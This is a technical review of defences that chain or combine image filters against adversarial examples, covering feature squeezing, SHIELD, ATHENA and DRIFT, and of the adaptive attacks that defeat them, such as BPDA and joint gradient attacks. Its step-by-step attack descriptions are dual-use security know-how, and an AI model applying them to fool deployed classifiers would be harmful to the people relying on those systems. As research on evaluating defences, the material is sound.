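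Detection rates also depend heavily on how many false positives the operator accepts. Xu and colleagues compared their system, feature squeezing, with MagNet, a detector whose filter is a trained neural network. They ran the comparison at MagNet's lower false positive rates. On MNIST, at a false positive rate of 0.40%, feature squeezing detected 78.75% of successful attacks and MagNet detected 95.61%. On CIFAR-10, at a rate of 1.28%, feature squeezing detected 61.88% and MagNet detected 50.46%.

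The results also depend on the classifier. In *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples*, Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) had earlier used a single 2 × 2 median filter with a CIFAR-10 network that was only 78.3% accurate. Their detector caught 95.3% of the adversarial images but also flagged 20.3% of the harmless ones. They attributed the false alarms to the network, whose predictions for many harmless images changed after light smoothing.

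All these figures are for static attackers; He and colleagues later evaded an early version of the joint detector with an adaptive attack.

### A filter in front of an adversarially trained network

Proponents also argue that filters can reinforce other defences, such as adversarial training. Xu and colleagues tested this on all 10,000 MNIST test images by combining 1-bit rounding with a network trained on PGD attacks with an L-infinity limit of 0.3. They used the filter to repair images rather than to detect attacks. At a distortion of 0.4, accuracy was 87.60% with the filter and an ordinary network, 14.84% with adversarial training alone, and 94.21% with both.

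This is a large gain, but the attacker in these experiments had full access to the network and did not know about the rounding filter. Most MNIST pixels are close to black or white, so a black pixel that the attacker raises by 0.4 still rounds back to black. The filter therefore removed most of the change before the image reached the network, which had been trained only on changes of up to 0.3. At distortions of 0.2 and 0.3, adversarial training alone did better than the filter alone.

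An attacker who knew about the rounding could target the grey pixels at the edges of the strokes, where a change of 0.4 can cross the cutoff. Photographs contain many more such pixels, and 1-bit rounding damages photographs far more than it damages MNIST digits. On CIFAR-10, the 1-bit detector needed a threshold of 1.9997 out of 2 to limit false alarms, and it detected 1.3% of attacks. The MNIST result is good evidence for combining a filter with adversarial training against a static attacker on nearly black-and-white pictures, but for little else.

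### Searching for a chain of filters

Choosing filters for a chain is harder than choosing them for parallel branches, because their order can matter and a filter can appear more than once. Seven operations can form about 6.7 million sequences of up to eight steps. In *Determining Sequence of Image Processing Technique (IPT) to Detect Adversarial Attacks*, Gupta, Akhtar and Dasgupta (2020) search for good sequences with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly keeps the better candidates and recombines them.

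Each filter has a short binary code, so a sequence of filters is a string of bits. The algorithm starts with a population of sequences and applies each one to a set of adversarial images and a set of harmless images. It subtracts each filtered image from its input and makes a histogram of the difference, which counts how many pixels changed by each amount. A sequence scores well if these histograms differ strongly between the two sets. The score is a weighted sum of five measures of that difference, including the gap between average histogram values, the Euclidean distance and the cross-entropy. The algorithm keeps the better half of the population, splices pairs of sequences together to make new ones, and flips bits with probability 0.05.

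The system applies the chosen sequence of filters to each new picture and flags the picture if its difference histogram falls in the range typical of attacked images. A filter removes or amplifies the attacker's changes, so it should alter an attacked picture by a different amount from a harmless one. Unlike feature squeezing, this method compares the filters' output with their input and doesn't use the classifier. It checks for traces of an attack whether or not the attack would have worked.

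Gupta and colleagues report F1 scores, which combine the share of attacks a detector finds with the share of its alarms that are correct, with 1 being perfect. The filter sequences they evolved against particular attacks scored between 0.75 and 0.99. Against PGD, for example, a greyscale conversion followed by two rounds of added noise scored 0.94 on MNIST, and two rounds of sharpening, a blur and an edge-preserving smoother scored 0.92 on CIFAR-10.

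These scores mostly come from testing a sequence on the attack that it evolved to detect. When they applied sequences evolved against FGSM to other attacks, the results varied widely:

| Attack | F1 on MNIST | F1 on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Basic iterative method | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| PGD | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| JSMA | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| DeepFool | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| Carlini and Wagner | 0.36 | 0.28 |

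If half the test images are adversarial, flagging every image gives an F1 score of 0.67. By that standard, the FGSM sequences were useless against the last three attacks. Gupta and colleagues conclude from the table that their method can detect unknown attacks, but the attacks it detected well are close relatives of FGSM. The table better supports their other argument, that different attacks require different sequences.

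They therefore keep a set of sequences. Over all attacks, one sequence gave an accuracy of 80%, three gave 90% and six gave 98%. But with six, the F1 score dropped to 0.90, and they note that more sequences bring more false alarms. An accuracy of 98% and an F1 score of 0.90 are compatible only if about a tenth of the test images were adversarial, and with so many harmless images, accuracy alone makes a detector look better than it is.

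Nearly all of these attacks were static. Gupta and colleagues ran an adaptive test using BPDA, the smooth-substitute technique, against one fixed sequence of blurring, pixelating and smoothing. The F1 score fell only slightly, from 0.93 to 0.91 on MNIST and from 0.91 to 0.89 on CIFAR-10. But BPDA is meant to fool a classifier behind a filter, while evading this detector requires an image whose difference histogram looks harmless. The small drop is therefore weak evidence of how the detector would perform against an attacker trying to produce such an image. A companion paper by Gupta, Dasgupta and Akhtar (2020), *Adversarial Input Detection Using Image Processing Techniques (IPT)*, claims that the method withstands adaptive attacks because it picks sequences at random for each input.

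### Checks before and after the classifier

In *Dual-filtering (DF) schemes for learning systems to prevent adversarial attacks*, Dasgupta and Gupta (2022) add a second check after the classifier. A sequence of filters first measures the noise in the picture, much as in the genetic search. If the picture passes, the classifier labels the unfiltered original. An outlier detector then compares the picture with harmless examples of the predicted class, so a picture labelled "7" has to resemble other sevens. The system varies the filter sequence and the outlier detector from one input to the next, and updates them as new pictures arrive.

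Dasgupta and Gupta use a genetic search to look for filter sequences with a high F1 score, a short processing time and high diversity. They measure diversity by the share of filter families represented in the sequence, such as edge detection, added noise and texture filters. They want diversity because of a test of about 30 filters on MNIST, with 250 adversarial images from each of four attacks. Each filter detected between 50% and 75% of the images, and the results varied by attack. They conclude that one filter from each family would work better than several from the same family.

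The test does not establish that different filters catch different attacks. Adding salt-and-pepper noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white, detected 75% of the images from all four attacks, and no filter did better on any of them. The results also lack false positive rates and do not show which images each filter missed. Two filters that each miss 25% of the images could together miss anywhere from none to 25%, and the case for combining them depends on how much their misses overlap.

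In their main MNIST experiment, Dasgupta and Gupta measured how 14 filters changed each of 30,000 harmless and 30,000 adversarial images. They trained a random forest, a standard statistical classifier, on these measurements to tell the two kinds of image apart, and it reached an F1 score of 0.999. A random forest trained on raw pixels, without filters, reached 0.970, so the task was already fairly easy and the filters removed most of the remaining errors. The training data included the attacks used in the test.

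The system did worse on colour photographs. In tests on individual classes, it detected 70% to 76% of JSMA images on CIFAR-10 and 62% to 63% on ImageNet, although the paper's summary comparison gives 98% for JSMA on CIFAR-10. Dasgupta and Gupta call an adaptive attack on their defence "impossible" because the filters and detectors keep changing. Their only experimental support is that they tried and failed to build a BPDA attack, which is weak evidence when only a defence's designers have attacked it.

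### Varied compression and layered protection

A combination can also use a single filter at different strengths. Strong JPEG compression removes more of the attacker's change than light compression but lowers clean accuracy. To try to avoid this trade-off, *SHIELD* (Das, Shanbhogue and colleagues, 2018) divides each picture into 8 × 8 pixel blocks and compresses each block at a quality chosen at random from 20, 40, 60 and 80. The lightly compressed blocks preserve detail, and the heavily compressed ones lose more of the attacker's change. Four networks, each retrained on images compressed at one of these qualities, then label the result, and the majority label is chosen.

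Das and colleagues tested the system on 50,000 ImageNet pictures. The attacker had full access to the original network but did not know about the defence. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with a limit of 4 brightness steps for the two FGSM attacks.

| Defence | No attack | Carlini and Wagner L2 | Iterative FGSM | FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.6 | 10.3 | 7.5 | 18.4 |
| JPEG, quality 90 | 74.8 | 74.4 | 55.2 | 45.1 |
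| JPEG, quality 20 | 67.7 | 67.3 | 62.4 | 55.8 |
| Median filter, 3 × 3 | 71.1 | 70.4 | 60.1 | 51.1 |
| SHIELD | 72.1 | 71.9 | 65.6 | 59.3 |

SHIELD beat each filter used alone by at least three points on the two FGSM attacks, and its clean accuracy was more than four points above that of quality 20. Light compression was better against Carlini and Wagner's attack, which made much smaller changes. Combining qualities may explain only part of SHIELD's lead, though, because the single filters in the table were tested without retrained networks. Retraining alone raised accuracy by more than seven points against large changes. A larger vote did not help much. Eight networks that each voted on eight compression levels, 64 votes in all, scored 60.1% against FGSM.

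Their other argument is speed. Compressing all 50,000 pictures took 107 seconds with ordinary JPEG and 150 seconds, or about 3 milliseconds per picture, with SHIELD's random version. Median filtering took about 14 times as long as ordinary JPEG. These times exclude the four networks, which add much more computation than the filter.

Das and colleagues do not expect compression to stop every attack. They recommend using it with other defences, because layered protection has a long record in computer security. The analogy is imperfect because an intruder in a network often has to get through one layer before learning anything about the next, while an attacker with a copy of SHIELD can compute one gradient through all its layers.

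Combinations did well in a 2017 competition in which attackers did not know the defences they would face. A simpler version of SHIELD, with three JPEG qualities and no random blocks or retraining, came 16th out of more than 100 entries. The top four entries all combined several components. In their 2018 conference slides, Xu and colleagues judged that none of those four was robust to an adaptive attacker.

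Five of SHIELD's eight original authors helped write *The Efficacy of SHIELD under Different Threat Models* (Cornelius, Das and colleagues, 2019), which tested the defence against an attacker with full access to the system. The attack replaced JPEG's rounding with a smooth approximation, averaged the raw scores over the four networks and four JPEG quality levels, and ran PGD for 20 steps with a perturbation limit of 16/255. SHIELD labelled 1.7% of 1,000 attacked images correctly, compared with 63.3% of unattacked ones. It gave 64.3% of the attacked images the attacker's target label, which was the one the system had considered least likely. Against an attacker who knew only the network architecture, accuracy was 38.1%.

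They also found that the original code mistakenly cropped every picture to its centre before classification. The attacks in the 2018 paper had not allowed for this extra filter, and according to Cornelius and colleagues, it contributed significantly to the robustness reported for SHIELD.

The re-evaluation also tested whether more varied networks would help. The original four all started from the same pretrained network, and their weights remained similar, with an average cosine similarity of 0.64, where 1 means identical direction. Training each network from scratch reduced this to 0.42. This made it harder for the attacker to force a chosen label, which worked on 48.9% of images instead of 64.3%, but it hardly helped accuracy, which was still only 2.2%. With the original networks, an attacker who could see just one of the four reduced the whole group's accuracy to 20.3%.

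## The case against: images that beat one filter often beat the rest

Most of the evidence for combining filters comes from static attackers. An adaptive attacker can look for one image that beats all the filters, and the difficulty depends largely on whether images that beat rounding also tend to beat smoothing. Warren He and colleagues tested this on feature squeezing and two other combined defences, and defeated all three.

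### Attacking one filter at a time

Their attack builds on Carlini and Wagner's. An optimiser looks for an image x′ that minimises

loss(x′) = ‖x′ − x‖² + c · J(F(x′), y),

where ‖x′ − x‖² is the squared L2 distortion and F(x′) is the classifier's list of raw scores. J is now a penalty that stays high while the classifier still gives the correct label y. The constant c sets how much a wrong label matters compared with a small change.

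A median filter lets gradients through, so He and colleagues included it in F and ran the attack as usual. Rounding blocks gradients, so they ran the optimiser on the classifier without rounding, rounded the image after every step, and checked whether the classifier got the rounded version wrong. They repeated this from several random starting points and kept the successful image with the least distortion.

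The table gives the average L2 distortion on up to 100 images per dataset. All of these attacks succeeded on every image.

| System attacked | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 1.38 | 0.214 |
| Rounding (1-bit on MNIST, 3-bit on CIFAR-10) | 3.86 | 0.945 |
| 2 × 2 median filter | 1.57 | 0.205 |
| Joint detector (original, rounded and smoothed copies) | 4.76 | 0.601 |

Only coarse rounding made the attacker change the image much more. On MNIST, rounding to 2 bits raised the required distortion to 1.69, while rounding to 3 bits raised it only to 1.43. The median filter hardly helped on either dataset, and larger windows were worse. With a 5 × 5 window on MNIST, the attacker needed a distortion of only 0.612, less than half what the unfiltered classifier required. Smoothing that strong probably erases so much of a thin pen stroke that the digit becomes easier to confuse with another.

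### Attacking the joint detector

To attack the joint detector, He and colleagues ran two copies of the classifier, one on the original image and one on the smoothed copy. Using gradients from both equally, they optimised for a wrong label, similar outputs and small distortion. They used the rounded copy to calculate the L1 score, but not for gradients. On MNIST, they kept an image only if the classifier mislabelled it and the score was below 0.3076, the threshold in an early version of feature squeezing.

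The attack used two branches to guide its changes to each picture and relied on random restarts to find a version that also got past the third. It succeeded on every picture. This is the paper's most direct evidence that a change designed for some filters can also work against another.

On MNIST, fooling the joint detector required 23% more distortion than fooling rounding alone. That is closer to the distortion needed to fool the strongest branch than to the sum for all three branches separately, which would be 6.81. He and colleagues call a distortion of 4.76 "very small", but it is equivalent to turning about 23 of a digit's 784 pixels from black to white. Most people would notice the change, though they could usually still read the digit. On CIFAR-10, a distortion of 0.601 spread evenly over the picture would change each colour value by about 3 steps out of 255.

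The attacked CIFAR-10 images also had an average L1 score of 0.168, compared with 0.225 for the original photographs. They therefore scored as less suspicious than harmless images, and lowering the detector's threshold would mostly have caused more false alarms.

### Why two filters seemed weaker than one on CIFAR-10

On CIFAR-10, beating the joint detector took less distortion (0.601) than beating 3-bit rounding alone (0.945). This looks impossible, since an image that makes every branch give a wrong label also beats rounding alone.

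One possible explanation is that the attack on rounding was weak. A measured distortion is only an upper bound on what an attacker needs, because a better search might find a smaller change. He et al. also tried another method, which searched only among images that were already rounded. It needed an average distortion of 2.32 instead of 0.945 against the same 3-bit rounding, and 7.48 instead of 3.86 against 1-bit rounding on MNIST. The worse attack made the same filter look about twice as strong. A third method might have brought 0.945 down below 0.601. The joint attack may have been a better way to attack rounding, since the gradient from the smoothed copy steers the search towards changes that survive filtering.

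The other explanation is that the rounded branch often still gave the correct label, which the detector can miss because it compares probabilities rather than labels. Suppose the classifier gives the wrong label a probability of 54% on the original image and 46% on the rounded copy, with the correct label taking the rest. The two images then get different labels, but the L1 score is only 0.16, slightly below the average for these attacks. Such near-ties are plausible because an attack that minimises distortion tends to stop just past the decision boundary. In their conference slides, He and colleagues favour this explanation, that the attacker doesn't have to fool the strongest component completely.

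The paper does not report how many of the successful images still had a wrong label after rounding, which would help to separate the two explanations. If the attack on rounding was poor, rounding was a weaker filter than it appeared. If near-ties went undetected, comparing probabilities made the combination easier to beat than its strongest part. Neither explanation supports the idea that adding the median filter made rounding stronger.

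### Networks trained to cover for each other

He et al. also attacked a combination of networks without filters. For MNIST, it consisted of a generalist trained on all ten digits and 20 specialists trained on subsets. For each digit, one specialist was trained on the digits that FGSM most often turned it into, and another on the rest. The designers, Abbasi and Gagné, hoped that no single image could fool the generalist and all the relevant specialists together.

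The attack added up the penalty J over every network that could output the target digit. It produced a unanimous wrong answer for every image, with an average distortion of 2.50. The paper reports that this is 81% more than the distortion needed to fool an ordinary classifier, but that comparison appears to use the 1.38 from the untargeted attack in the table above. The attack on the specialists was harder because it had to produce a particular, randomly chosen digit. In their slides, He and colleagues put the increase at only 6%.

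Philippon and Gagné (2023), in *Improved Robustness Against Adaptive Attacks With Ensembles and Error-Correcting Output Codes*, write that most defences based on several networks remain vulnerable to adaptive attacks. But they report better results when each network learns to group the classes differently and the system identifies the class from the pattern of the networks' answers.

### Do the failures go together?

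An attacker who can beat each of three detectors on 20% of images would beat all three at once on only 0.8% of images if the failures were independent, but on 20% if they always coincided.

He and colleagues used CIFAR-10 to measure how often the three separately designed detectors mentioned earlier fail on the same images. In the table below, the "pixel detector" is a network trained to tell adversarial images from ordinary ones. The "layer detector" is a similar network that examines the classifier's internal signals instead of the picture. The "density detector" uses statistics to judge whether the signals in the classifier's last hidden layer are unusual. Each row shows how often images designed to beat one detector also beat the others.

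| Images designed against | Beat pixel detector | Beat layer detector | Beat density detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel detector | 100% | 43% | 96% |
| Layer detector | 51% | 100% | 92% |
| Density detector | 21% | 18% | 100% |

These failures are correlated. The pixel detector missed 51% of the images designed against the layer detector and 21% of those designed against the density detector. If the failures were independent, those shares would be about the same. The higher share for the layer detector's images makes sense, since the pixel and layer detectors are both networks trained for the same task. The density detector missed nearly all the images designed against either of the others, but this is weaker evidence of a connection because that detector may simply be easy to beat.

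An attacker can exploit this without designing a joint attack or even knowing about the other two detectors. Of the images designed against the layer detector, 51% beat the pixel detector and 92% beat the density detector. Those two groups must overlap, so at least 43% of the images beat all three detectors.

Attacking all three detectors together worked on every image. The average distortion rose from 0.11 for the undefended network to 0.18, an increase of about 60%. This was larger than the 23% that the joint detector added to rounding on MNIST, but the distortion was still too small to see. He and colleagues write that it was not much more than the strongest detector required alone.

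Low transfer between detectors is not enough to protect a system. Only 18% of the images designed against the density detector also beat the layer detector, but the joint attack found other images that beat both.

The three detectors examine the unfiltered picture, or the signals it produces in the classifier, and none is an input filter, so the table cannot show how often an image that beats rounding also beats smoothing. The re-evaluation of SHIELD, the JPEG defence, is closer to that case, and there images designed against one of its four networks often fooled the whole group. However, *Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning* (2022) found that attacks designed for one defence do not transfer well to others, and took this as a reason to combine defences. Transfer probably depends on how similar the defences are, as it did for the three detectors.

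### Beating the filters without knowing about them

An attacker may not need to know about the filters. In *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength*, Sharma and Chen (2018) adjusted standard attacks, which don't take the filters into account, to produce more confident mistakes. In Carlini and Wagner's attack, the setting κ controls how far the wrong label's raw score must exceed all the others. Xu and colleagues had tested with κ = 10. Sharma and Chen raised it in steps up to 40 on MNIST and 70 on CIFAR-10, and tested the resulting images on the published joint detectors with their original thresholds.

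A larger lead helps the attack because filtering usually removes only part of it. Suppose smoothing reduces the wrong label's lead by 12 points. An image with a lead of 10 returns to the correct label, and the classifier's outputs for the unfiltered and smoothed copies differ greatly. An image with a lead of 40 still has a lead of 28, so the classifier gives the same wrong label nearly all the probability on both copies, and the L1 score is close to zero. With two labels, a remaining lead of about 6.5 is enough to keep the score below even the strict MNIST threshold of 0.0029.

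The results below are for the version of the attack that accepts any wrong label. The attack succeeds if the image fools the classifier and gets past the joint detector.

| Dataset | Required lead κ | Success | Average L2 | Average L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 0% | 1.96 | 0.57 |
| MNIST | 20 | 15% | 2.47 | 0.67 |
| MNIST | 30 | 64% | 3.02 | 0.75 |
| MNIST | 40 | 87% | 3.59 | 0.83 |
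| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 32% | 0.27 | 0.03 |
| CIFAR-10 | 30 | 78% | 0.71 | 0.07 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 96% | 1.42 | 0.13 |
| CIFAR-10 | 70 | 100% | 2.83 | 0.24 |

The average distortions apparently include images the detector caught, because the paper gives a distortion even where success was 0%. A related attack that also penalises the total change over all pixels did better on MNIST, succeeding on 95% of images at κ = 30 with an average L2 distortion of 3.26.

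Sharma and Chen describe the successful images as having "minimal visual distortion", but this understates the changes on MNIST, where an L-infinity distortion of 0.83 means that at least one pixel went most of the way from black to white. The CIFAR-10 results are stronger evidence against the detector. At κ = 10, the attack beat the detector on about a third of the images with an average L-infinity distortion close to the usual limit of 8/255. The basic iterative method beat it on every image, but with an average distortion of 0.070, more than twice that limit.

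These results mostly concern the threshold and the strength of the attack. They undermine the high detection rates in the original experiments, which depended partly on attackers stopping at modest confidence. They do not measure whether three filters are better than one under a stronger attack, because Sharma and Chen tested only the joint detectors.

### The reply: smaller changes and random cutoffs

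Xu and colleagues responded by running the adaptive attack on their own MNIST network, using code that He and colleagues had shared. Their newer detector had a threshold of 0.0029, compared with 0.3076 in the version that He and colleagues had beaten. The attack's success rate fell from 100% to 68% when any wrong label counted as a success. It was 44% when the target was the next digit and 24% when the target was the digit that the classifier considered least likely. Xu and colleagues attribute the difference to the better network and the stricter threshold. The attack took around 20 seconds per image, about 60 times as long as the ordinary Carlini and Wagner attack, but that delay would deter few attackers.

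Xu and colleagues also objected that the attack could change any pixel by any amount, since an attacker with no limit can always replace a picture with something else. The successful untargeted images had an average L-infinity distortion of 0.79, and some were hard to recognise. When Xu and colleagues clipped every change to 0.3, a common limit for MNIST, the success rates fell to 1%, 0% and 0%.

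This objection is fair and considerably weakens the MNIST result of He and colleagues, but it does not establish that the detector is secure within the limit. The attack minimises L2 distortion, which encourages large changes to a few pixels, and clipping removes those changes. An attack designed for an L-infinity limit of 0.3 might do better. MNIST is also the most favourable dataset for rounding.

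Xu and colleagues did not test the adaptive attack on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet because they lacked a version of the non-local means filter that worked with the attack code. On CIFAR-10, a distortion limit would not have made the detector reliable, since it had already missed nearly half of the very small changes made by the static basic iterative method.

They also proposed making the filters unpredictable by drawing the rounding cutoff from a normal distribution with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.0625, instead of always rounding at 0.5. They then designed a new attack against cutoffs of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 at once. None of the attacks in the table had a distortion limit.

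| Attacker's aim | Fixed cutoff | Random cutoff, old attack | Random cutoff, new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any wrong digit | 68% | 17.0% | 46.5% |
| Next digit | 44% | 16.2% | 34.5% |
| Least likely digit | 24% | 7.6% | 28.5% |

The random cutoff reduced the old attack's success by about 60% to 75%, but a new attack that covered just three cutoffs recovered most of the loss. When the target was the least likely digit, the new attack did slightly better than the old one had against a fixed cutoff. It needed larger changes, with an average L2 distortion of 3.63 instead of 2.80 for untargeted images, and it produced more images that people would find suspicious. Randomness therefore made the attack harder on MNIST, but the large initial drop occurred mostly because the old attack was not designed for a random cutoff.

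### More branches, and more varied ones

Perhaps two or three filters are too few. In *ATHENA*, Meng, Su and colleagues (2020) argue for using many varied branches, each of which can be weak alone. They built 72 branches for MNIST and 22 for CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes. The transformations included rotating, flipping, shifting and stretching the picture, adding or removing noise, reducing the number of colours, median smoothing and JPEG compression. Each branch had its own classifier, trained on pictures that had gone through that branch's transformation.

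The methods tested included the usual votes and averages, a vote among each branch's top two labels, and a branch chosen at random. Against static attackers, the combinations usually beat a random branch by a wide margin. For one JSMA attack on CIFAR-100, a random branch misclassified 52.25% of images, an adversarially trained network 50.4%, and the average of the raw scores 34.64%.

On CIFAR-100, branches with different kinds of transformation made fewer mistakes together than branches that all rotated or all shifted the picture. Adding branches also made an unlucky choice of branches less harmful. Meng and colleagues drew random sets of branches several times, and the worst set's error rate against one of Carlini and Wagner's attacks fell from 50% with 2 branches to 26% with 14.

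Meng and colleagues measured diversity as the number of images that the weakest branch labels correctly minus the number that every branch labels correctly. If the weakest of three branches gets 60 images right and all three get the same 40 right, the diversity is 20. This counts the images that the weakest branch gets right and at least one other gets wrong, but not the images that every branch gets wrong, which matter more to an attacker. They also measured it on attacks against the undefended network, which weren't designed to make the branches fail together.

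ATHENA's white-box test on CIFAR-100 tries to fool enough branches to win the majority vote. The attack picks a branch that still gives the correct label and adds one small FGSM step against it. It then sets aside every branch that the new image fools and moves on to another. It stops when it has won the vote or reached the distortion limit, which ATHENA measures as the L2 distortion divided by the L2 norm of the whole image.

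| Distortion limit | Attack success | Average branches fooled, out of 22 | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 7.4% | 1 | Under 2 seconds |
| 0.275 | 71.8% | 18 | 34 seconds |

For a picture of medium brightness, a limit of 0.05 lets the attacker change each colour value by roughly 6 steps if the change is spread evenly, and a limit of 0.275 allows about 35. The attack therefore rarely succeeded near the usual distortion limit, and mostly succeeded when it could make changes that anyone would see. Taken at face value, this is better evidence for combining filters than anything in the feature-squeezing experiments.

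But the attack was weak. It used single FGSM steps, and He and colleagues had warned three years earlier that FGSM can fail where attacks that optimise over many steps succeed. It handled the branches one at a time instead of seeking a change that would fool them all. It also never returned to a branch it had already fooled, so a later step could restore the correct label there. The 7.4% is therefore a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve, and the true figure may be much higher.

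Meng and colleagues also ran a stronger attack that averaged its objective over the branches and over random rotations, shifts and noise. It succeeded more often as the attacker learned about more branches, and it didn't need larger changes to the images, although it took longer to compute. They conclude that ATHENA still blocks attacks designed to beat it, and they suggest adding a detector, which caught 89.8% of the white-box images on MNIST. Those images were designed to beat the vote, not the detector. The three detectors that He and colleagues combined had also looked useful before they were attacked directly.

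### Several resolutions at once

A more elaborate defence combines filtered copies inside a single network. Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, shrink a 32 × 32 picture to 16 × 16, 8 × 8 and 4 × 4 pixels and enlarge each version back to full size. They add random noise, small shifts and changes in contrast and colour, then give the network all four versions together. Fine detail survives only in the version that was never shrunk, so an attacker has to make changes that work at several scales.

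They also take a prediction from many of the network's layers, not only the last one. This relies on the promising finding that attacks transfer poorly between layers. Attacks designed to fool the last layer hardly affected predictions from earlier layers, and attacks on early or middle layers mostly affected layers near their target. If the last layer labelled a picture of a dog "car", the middle layers might still label it "dog".

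A rule called CrossMax combines the layers' predictions and is meant to stop one very confident layer from outweighing the rest. It first subtracts each layer's highest score from all of that layer's scores, so that the layer's top-scoring label has a score of 0. Then, for each label, it subtracts the highest score that any layer gives that label from all of the label's scores. Finally, it takes each label's third-highest score across the layers and picks the label for which this score is highest.

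For example, suppose three layers each give "cat" a score of 5 and "dog" a score of 3, while a fourth layer, fooled by the attacker, gives "cat" 0 and "dog" 100. Dog's average score is 27.25 and cat's is 3.75, so dog wins if the scores are averaged. Under CrossMax, cat's third-highest score is 0 and dog's is −2, so cat wins.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan tested the design with AutoAttack at 8/255, using its setting for randomised defences. The best version, which combined three such networks, reached about 72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 without adversarial training. The best published results at the time were 73.7% and 42.7%, both from adversarial training. Adding some adversarial training to the new design raised its scores to about 78% and 51%.

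A stronger attack removed most of this robustness. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) trained a single-network version with the published code. They replaced CrossMax with a plain average, designed adversarial images against that easier target, and tested them on the real defence. The table shows robust accuracy on 100 images per dataset as they improved the attack.

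| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| PGD against the plain average | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Also averaging gradients over random draws | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| Also more steps, more draws and another loss function | 11.3% | 13.8% |

The largest or second-largest drop on each dataset came from replacing CrossMax with an average. CrossMax had been hiding a useful gradient, because its result for each label depends on whichever layer ranks third, and the gradient jumps between layers as the ranking changes. Fort and Lakshminarayanan had intended these jumps to hinder attackers. The jumps did hinder AutoAttack, but images that beat the average often beat CrossMax as well.

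As with the three detectors, images designed against one layer often failed against the others, but attacking all the layers together produced images that defeated the defence.

This re-evaluation shows that attacks need checking as well as defences. Its first version wrongly reported a robust accuracy near zero. The attack ran in up to 20 rounds, each of which measured the 8/255 limit from the previous round's result instead of from the original picture. In *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, Fort (2025) found that the changes reached almost 16/255 after two rounds and could reach 160/255 by the end. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged the error, and the figures in the table come from their corrected version.

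Fort also attacked a stronger version of the defence within the proper limit and measured a preliminary robust accuracy above 20% on CIFAR-100. This is compatible with the 13.8% that Zhang and colleagues found for a different model. Both figures are far below 48% but above zero, so the design seems to add some robustness, though much less than adversarial training does.

Fort raises a different objection, that some successful attacks may have really changed what the picture shows. At a lecture, he displayed an altered picture of a house that the system labelled "road" and one of the sea that it labelled "mountain". He asked the audience to choose from a short list of labels, and most people agreed with the system. If such changes were common, robust accuracy would understate how well the defence works. But two small, blurry pictures and a limited choice of labels are not enough to show that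 they are common, and Zhang and colleagues found that only some of their successful changes looked meaningful.

### Training the filters to disagree

Instead of hoping that different filters will fail on different images, a developer can train them to. Guesmi and Shafique (2025), in *DRIFT*, argue that attacks transfer between filters because the filters' gradients point in similar directions. If gᵢ and gⱼ are the gradients that an attacker computes through filters i and j, they measure the agreement as

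Γ = (gᵢ · gⱼ / (‖gᵢ‖ ‖gⱼ‖))²,

the squared cosine of the angle between the gradients. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

DRIFT places four small trainable filters in front of a classifier whose weights stay fixed. Each filter is a two-layer network that adds a correction to the image. Training rewards the filters for keeping the correct label on clean and attacked images, and penalises them when their gradients align. On ImageNet, one classifier with these filters had a clean accuracy of 84.66% and a robust accuracy of 74.30% against AutoAttack at 4/255, compared with 14.29% for JPEG compression at quality 75.

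In that test, the attacker knew the classifier but not the filters. This favours DRIFT, because its filters were trained on PGD images designed against the same unfiltered classifier at the same limit. Guesmi and Shafique also report gains against adaptive attackers, which would be much better evidence if others confirmed them.

Their theory bounds how well an attack designed for one filter transfers to the others, but an adaptive attacker can design one change to fool all of them. By the geometry set out earlier, fooling four equally strong filters with gradients at right angles takes only about twice the L2 distortion of fooling one. Gradients that point in opposite directions would make the attack far harder, but squaring the cosine gives them the same score as identical gradients, so the training penalises them just as heavily.

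## Does a chain of filters stop attacks or only hide the gradient?

Most of the attacks described so far follow the gradient. A chain of filters can make the gradient useless to the attacker without removing any adversarial images, an effect called gradient masking. When the attack fails, people may then think the chain is more robust than it is. This mistake is especially easy to make with long, random chains.

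### How a chain spoils the gradient

The attacker works out the gradient backwards, from the classifier's loss to the pixels, and multiplies by each filter's Jacobian (its table of slopes) on the way. For a chain of three filters,

∇ₓL = J₁ᵀ J₂ᵀ J₃ᵀ ∇_zL,

where z is the filtered picture that the classifier receives. Since the slope of rounding is almost always zero, a single rounding filter makes the whole product zero, however smooth the other filters are.

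Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, describe three ways a defence can spoil the gradient. Rounding "shatters" it, leaving it missing or wrong. Random filters make it "stochastic", so the direction that works for one draw of the noise may be wrong for the next. In very deep computations the gradient can vanish or explode, because it is a product of many factors and can become extremely small or large. A long chain of random filters can have all three problems.

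### BPDA and EOT

BPDA works around shattered gradients. The attacker runs the image through the real filter and the classifier. To compute the gradient, they replace the filter's derivative with that of a smooth function that behaves similarly. They then change the image slightly in the resulting direction and repeat.

Suppose a pixel has a value of 0.47, a filter rounds it to 0 or 1, and the classifier gives the wrong label if it receives a 1. The true gradient with respect to the pixel is zero. But the classifier's own gradient, at the rounded value of 0, shows that a higher value would favour the wrong label. The attacker therefore treats the rounding as if it had a slope of 1 and raises the pixel in steps of 0.01. The rounded value stays at 0 for the first three steps. The fourth step takes the pixel to 0.51, which rounds to 1, and the label changes.

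A slope of 1 is a reasonable guess for any filter whose output looks much like its input. For other filters, the attacker can train a small network to imitate the filter and use the network's slopes. The attacker must still run the real filter in the forward pass. When Athalye and colleagues used the substitute in both the forward and backward passes, the attack either failed or became many times less effective.

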